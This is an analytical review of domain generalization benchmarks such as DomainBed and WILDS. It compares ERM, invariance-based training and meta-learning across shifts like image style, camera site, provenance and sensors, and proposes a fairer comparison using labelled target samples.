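In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hide one environment of a dataset, train on the others and measure accuracy in the hidden one. They do this for each environment and average the results. For every algorithm and hidden environment, they try 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of any invariance penalty. The 2021 version covers 14 algorithms on seven datasets. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which required training 58,000 models.

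In DomainBed, every algorithm starts from the same 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, except on the two MNIST datasets, where a small network is enough. The training photographs are randomly cropped, flipped, changed in colour and occasionally converted to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this augmentation as a way of removing features, since a model can't rely on a colour that keeps changing. ERM therefore has some protection against unstable colours, which may leave less for other methods to gain.

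Methods should be compared under the same conditions because scores from separate papers are hard to compare. For example, a method called RSC was originally reported to reach 87.8% accuracy on PACS, above the 85.5% of DomainBed's ERM, but it reached 85.2% in DomainBed's own tests. The choice of network can also affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by about five points on average across the five datasets of real images.

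### Choosing settings without target data

A user without target labels can't check which settings work in the target environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- **Training examples:** accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- **Left-out environments:** accuracy in whole training environments, each left out of training in turn.
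- **Target labels:** accuracy on labelled target examples. They call this rule an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

The table gives accuracy under each rule, averaged over all seven datasets and then for Colored MNIST alone.

| Method | All seven, training examples | All seven, left-out environments | All seven, target labels | Colored MNIST, training examples | Colored MNIST, left-out environments | Colored MNIST, target labels |
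|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| MLDG | 66.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 36.7% | 58.2% |
| ARM | 66.1% | 62.2% | 68.1% | 56.2% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point on average under any of the model-selection rules, but in their results CORAL leads by 1.8 points when they select models by holding out whole training environments. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. Some ties are to be expected, because most of these methods behave like ERM when the penalty weight is close to zero.

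Colored MNIST shows why the model-selection rule matters. It has three environments, in which colour agrees with the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of images, and DomainBed tests on each in turn after training on the other two. When the 10% environment is the target, predicting from colour scores 85% on images held out from the training environments, and predicting from shape scores 75%. Choosing by that accuracy favours settings under which the invariance penalty has very little effect, so IRM relies on colour just as ERM does and scores about 10% in the target.

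When either of the other environments is hidden, colour correlates with the label in opposite directions in the two that remain. Colour then agrees with the label on only 45% or 50% of the pooled images, so even ERM relies on shape and can reach 75% accuracy. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to what nearly every method scores.

ARM's 56.2% probably comes from the same two targets. In both cases, colour usually agrees with the label in one training environment and rarely does in the other, and unlabelled images can show which of the two the target resembles. An ideal adaptive model would score 90%, 80% and 10% on the three targets, or 60% on average. ARM's lead is therefore plausible evidence that it adapts, but not that it can adapt to a reversal absent from training.

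Holding out whole environments for validation resembles the real problem more closely, but it works badly here. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the target environment, and 80% and 10% of the time in the two training environments. A model trained on either training environment alone learns a colour rule that is usually wrong in the other, so a model that guesses scores higher in validation than a well-trained one. Guessing in two targets and following colour in the third gives an average accuracy of 36.7%, which is ERM's score.

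IRM beats ERM by 10 points on Colored MNIST when labelled target images are used to select the model. But this selection rule uses a fifth of the target's images, which is enough to train a model on them directly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried a smaller labelled sample, but found that the results varied too much to be useful.

WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2021, contains ten datasets of images, text and graphs with naturally occurring shifts. It provides separate environments for choosing settings. In its Camelyon17 dataset, models train on three hospitals, researchers choose settings on a fourth, and the fifth is the target. This avoids using target labels, but it helps only if the fourth hospital differs from the training hospitals in much the same way as the fifth does.

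### Scores by type of shift

Two benchmarks extend the comparison beyond photographs. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts DomainBed to text collected from several sources. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models that combine several kinds of recording, such as sound and vibration.

The table shows their results beside those from DomainBed, with settings chosen on training examples. Each row comes from a single study. The hospital row is from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, and the user row is from *Adaptive Risk Minimization*. Scores are average accuracies, except in the provenance row, which gives worst-group accuracy.

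| Shift and dataset | What changes | Target data used | ERM | Invariance | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image style (PACS) | Photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches | ARM: unlabelled batch. Others: none | 85.5% | IRM 83.5%, CORAL 86.2% | MLDG 84.9%, ARM 85.1% |
| Image style (Office-Home) | Art, clipart, product pictures or photographs | ARM: unlabelled batch. Others: none | 66.5% | IRM 64.3%, CORAL 68.7% | MLDG 66.8%, ARM 64.8% |
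| Camera location (TerraIncognita) | Site where a camera photographs wild animals | ARM: unlabelled batch. Others: none | 46.1% | IRM 47.6%, CORAL 47.6% | MLDG 47.7%, ARM 45.5% |
| Reversed shortcut (Colored MNIST) | Relation of colour to label | ARM: unlabelled batch. Others: none | 51.5% | IRM 52.0%, CORAL 51.5% | MLDG 51.5%, ARM 56.2% |
| Hospital (Camelyon17, from WILDS) | Staining of tissue slides | None | 90.2% | IRM 90.2% | Not tested |
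| User (FEMNIST) | Handwriting | ARM-BN: unlabelled batch. Others: none | 80.1% | DANN 82.3% | ARM-BN 85.7% |
| Provenance (clinical notes and online posts) | Relation of source to label | None | 57% | IRM 59%, CORAL 58% | Fish 56% |
| Sensor (motor faults) | Operating conditions of the motor | None | 69.9% | JAT 70.9% | Not tested |

When the shift is in image style, CORAL leads on both datasets, beating ERM by 0.7 and 2.2 points, while IRM trails ERM by about two points on each. MLDG originally outperformed pooled training on PACS, but that gain disappears with DomainBed's larger network and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, doubt that this is a realistic problem, since anyone who wants to classify cartoons could label a few.

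When the shift is in camera location, accuracy depends far more on the site than on the method. With settings chosen using target labels, ERM scored 60.1% at the easiest site and 43.2% at the hardest. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) repeated the ERM experiment and reported an average accuracy of 48.6%, compared with 53.0% in DomainBed. This 4.4-point difference is larger than ERM's lead over IRM, MLDG or ARM under the same selection rule, so beating ERM's published score by two points is very weak evidence that a new method is better.

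Improving ordinary training can also help more than using a specialised objective. *ERM++* (2023) improves how ERM uses its training data, chooses among model parameters and regularises the weights. It reports an improvement of over 5% compared with standard ERM across five datasets, and better results than the best specialised methods of the time.

A new camera site usually has a different mix of species as well as a different background. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, design an MLDG-style method for such combined shifts. They show that the loss in a held-out environment exceeds the loss in the others by at most

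$$\sum_c |\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)|\,R_{-i,c} \;+\; L\sum_c \pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c}).$$

Here $\pi_i(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$ in the held-out environment, $\pi_{-i}(c)$ is its frequency in the other environments, and $R_{-i,c}$ is the loss on that class in the others. $W_1$ measures the distance between the class's features in the held-out environment and in the others, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. Matching features can reduce only the second sum. If a rare species with a high error rate becomes common, the loss can rise even when the species' features stay the same.

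Yeom and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy on standard benchmarks and on ones with many rare classes. Their theory supports the training method less than it appears to. The bound that connects their alignment loss to the second sum, a weighted average of distances, also adds the diameter of the feature space. That average can never exceed the diameter, so the bound holds however poorly the features match.

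**Hospitals and users.** Both scores on Camelyon17 depend on the careful tuning described earlier. Meta-learning has its clearest success in the table on FEMNIST, but only ARM-BN received target data. Unlabelled samples helped much less on the Amazon reviews.

Provenance shift is a change in the relation between a data source and the label. For example, a clinic may first supply a study with notes mainly from patients with drug problems, then with notes from all patients. Tan and colleagues simulate this by choosing which texts to include. In training, 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other have a positive label, and in the target these rates are swapped. A classifier that learned to predict the label from the source alone would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the target.

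None of the invariance penalties improved the worst group's accuracy by more than about two points on average. IRM is poorly suited to this shift because the label frequencies differ between the training sources. As in the earlier example of label shift, a phrase that is equally typical of positive notes at both sources then predicts the label more strongly at one source than the other, so IRM may discard the phrase even though it is a sound feature. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of DANN that matches features separately for each label suits the shift better in theory but still scored 56%, slightly below ERM.

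The simplest method, discarding texts until each label was equally common in both sources, worked best and raised the worst group's accuracy to 65%. Repeating texts to achieve the same balance raised it to 64%. Both methods require every combination of source and label to occur in training. Stopping ERM's training at the best moment, even when target labels were used to choose it, did not close the gap between training and target conditions.

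Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks using nine methods on action recognition, sentiment analysis and motor faults. The motor-fault dataset has four operating conditions, and each serves in turn as the target. JAT, which extends DANN's adversarial training to several sensors, gained one point over ERM. MOOSA, which learns to predict one sensor's features from another's, gained eight points.

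Dong and colleagues describe the gains of specialised methods as marginal overall. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method gained one point, but not motor faults. The stronger finding is that gains don't carry over between problems. The method with the best average on kitchen videos came last on motor faults, below ERM.

Target data would help much more than a better method. On the hardest operating condition, ERM scored 42% and the best method 51%, while a model trained on data from that condition scored 99.8%. The benchmark includes no method that adapts to a few labelled target samples, so it doesn't show how many samples would be enough.

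### Whether the benchmarks test invariance

A tie with ERM is evidence against invariance-based training only if the benchmark includes a shift that makes ERM's shortcuts fail. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that most popular benchmarks don't include such a shift. If a shift reverses how the features that models exploit relate to the labels, then models that do better in the training environments should not consistently do better in the target. On Colored MNIST, for example, the colour rule is 10 percentage points more accurate than the shape rule in training but 65 points less accurate in the target.

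On most benchmarks, however, accuracy in new environments rises steadily with accuracy in the training environments, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". The shortcuts apparently still work well enough on these benchmarks that removing them helps little. DomainBed's results with larger networks fit this view, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that accuracy in the training environments is a dominant influence on accuracy in new ones.

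A benchmark that reverses a correlation at test time may still fail to separate the methods if the training data also contains a reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. If colour agrees with the label on 70% of the new environment's images, it agrees on 80% of the pooled training images and predicts the label better than shape does, so standard methods still fail in the environment with 10% agreement. If colour agrees on only 20% of the new images, the pooled figure falls to 63%. ERM then relies on shape without any penalty, and the standard methods' accuracy becomes similar across environments.

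Salaudeen's argument explains the ties on PACS better than the results on provenance. Tan and colleagues found no strong relation between a model's accuracy in training conditions and its accuracy after the reversal, so their datasets appear to meet his criterion. Yet both ERM and the invariance-based methods fail on them. Better benchmarks may therefore reveal ERM's weakness without showing that current alternatives overcome it.

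Real shifts may also be too mild for discarding features to help. In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared predictors on 16 tabular tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used all available features were more accurate in new environments than models restricted to causes of the label. This is evidence against predicting from causes alone, which is only one form of invariance. In the earlier disease example, the best invariant predictor used a stable symptom as well as causes, but using every feature was better when the shift was small.

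The ranking of methods also varies between benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores for 22 methods. Retraining the last layer on balanced data ranked first on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, but second to last on NICO++, another image dataset. They found similar differences among the WILDS datasets.

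To explain this, Bell and colleagues measure how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from its shortcut:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels in the worst group} \mid \text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels in the worst group} \mid \text{inputs, ERM model})}.$$

The reweighted model gives rare combinations of label and shortcut more weight in training. A high $K$ means this helps the worst group considerably. $K$ is 1.32 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on Colored MNIST and $-0.47$ on NICO++, so the shortcut is evidently not what makes NICO++ hard. A method that corrects shortcuts can therefore succeed on the first two datasets and fail on NICO++ without the results contradicting each other.

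Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that works best on the benchmark with the most similar $K$. In their test, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, which is modest evidence. Computing $K$ also requires labels for the shortcut. The datasets mostly test performance on rare groups that already appear in training, which is an easier problem than generalizing to an unseen hospital.

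*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 classes with 20 artistic styles in each of 12 image datasets. In its experiments, having more groups changed which methods ranked highest, although simple balancing remained competitive.

More training environments may even make invariance less useful. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove that requiring features to satisfy an invariance condition across more environments can't increase the information they retain about the label, and usually reduces it. In their experiments, adding environments under a fixed training budget first raised target accuracy and then lowered it. The theorem doesn't imply this fall, because the lost information could be misleading in the target. The fixed budget could also contribute, since it leaves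 less training for each environment. Rosenfeld found that IRM needs many environments, which help to exclude unstable features, but they can also exclude useful features that only some environments share.

### A fair comparison with target labels

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) tests invariant features in medical image segmentation, using a frozen network whose features change little between scanners and types of scan. Training on these features alone did not beat training on the original images with strong augmentation. The paper's method, MaskGen, supplies both and randomly hides some of them during training, so the model can't rely on the original image alone.

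The benefit of augmentation in this study varied greatly with the shift. Random image filters and mixing raised the score for overlap with the true outline (100 is perfect) from 83.0 to 84.1 for prostate scans from new sites, and from 25.3 to 50.3 for pancreas scans from a different imaging phase. MaskGen uses no target samples, so its good results with few training labels don't show how well it adapts.

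None of these benchmarks gives ERM, invariance-based training and meta-learning the same labelled target samples. The earlier studies of earthquakes and crops supplied target labels but included no invariance-based method. Kostin and colleagues and Londschien and colleagues tested invariance with target labels but included no meta-learning method. A fair comparison would combine the two designs:

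1. Train all three types of model from the same pretrained network, on the same environments and with the same number of trials for tuning. Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels, which reveals less about the test images.
2. Choose settings by leaving out each training environment in turn, adapting to K of its labelled examples and measuring accuracy on the rest.
3. Draw K labelled target samples and give the same ones to every model. Allow each model, including the invariant one, to retrain its last layer or all its layers.
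4. Give every model the same access to unlabelled target inputs, including any that it would use through batch normalisation.
5. Include each model without adaptation, and a model trained on the K samples alone.
6. Repeat the test for several values of K, many random samples and many target environments.

Adapting in step 2 should avoid the problem that leaving out environments causes on Colored MNIST, because a well-trained model can use the K labels to correct the direction of its colour rule and no longer looks worse than guessing. Any target labels researchers use to choose settings must count towards K, which rules out the separate validation sets in the Project and Probe and crop experiments.

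Fine-tuning the invariant model on the same labels as the meta-learned model separates the benefit of meta-learning from the benefit of having labels. If invariance-based training on Colored MNIST has removed colour from the features, retraining the last layer can't recover it, and retraining every layer may take many labels. ERM's features contain colour and may also contain shape, so ERM could adapt better than the invariant model despite having much lower accuracy before adaptation. The test would show whether invariance-based training, which protects against the shift when there are no labels from the new environment (K = 0), makes adaptation slower once there are some.

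Detecting small differences between methods would require many target environments. At the four TerraIncognita sites, IRM's accuracy differs from ERM's by $-2.9$, $+0.5$, $-3.0$ and $-4.6$ points, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Detecting an average difference of one point at two standard errors would take $(2 \times 2.2 / 1)^2 \approx 19$ sites.
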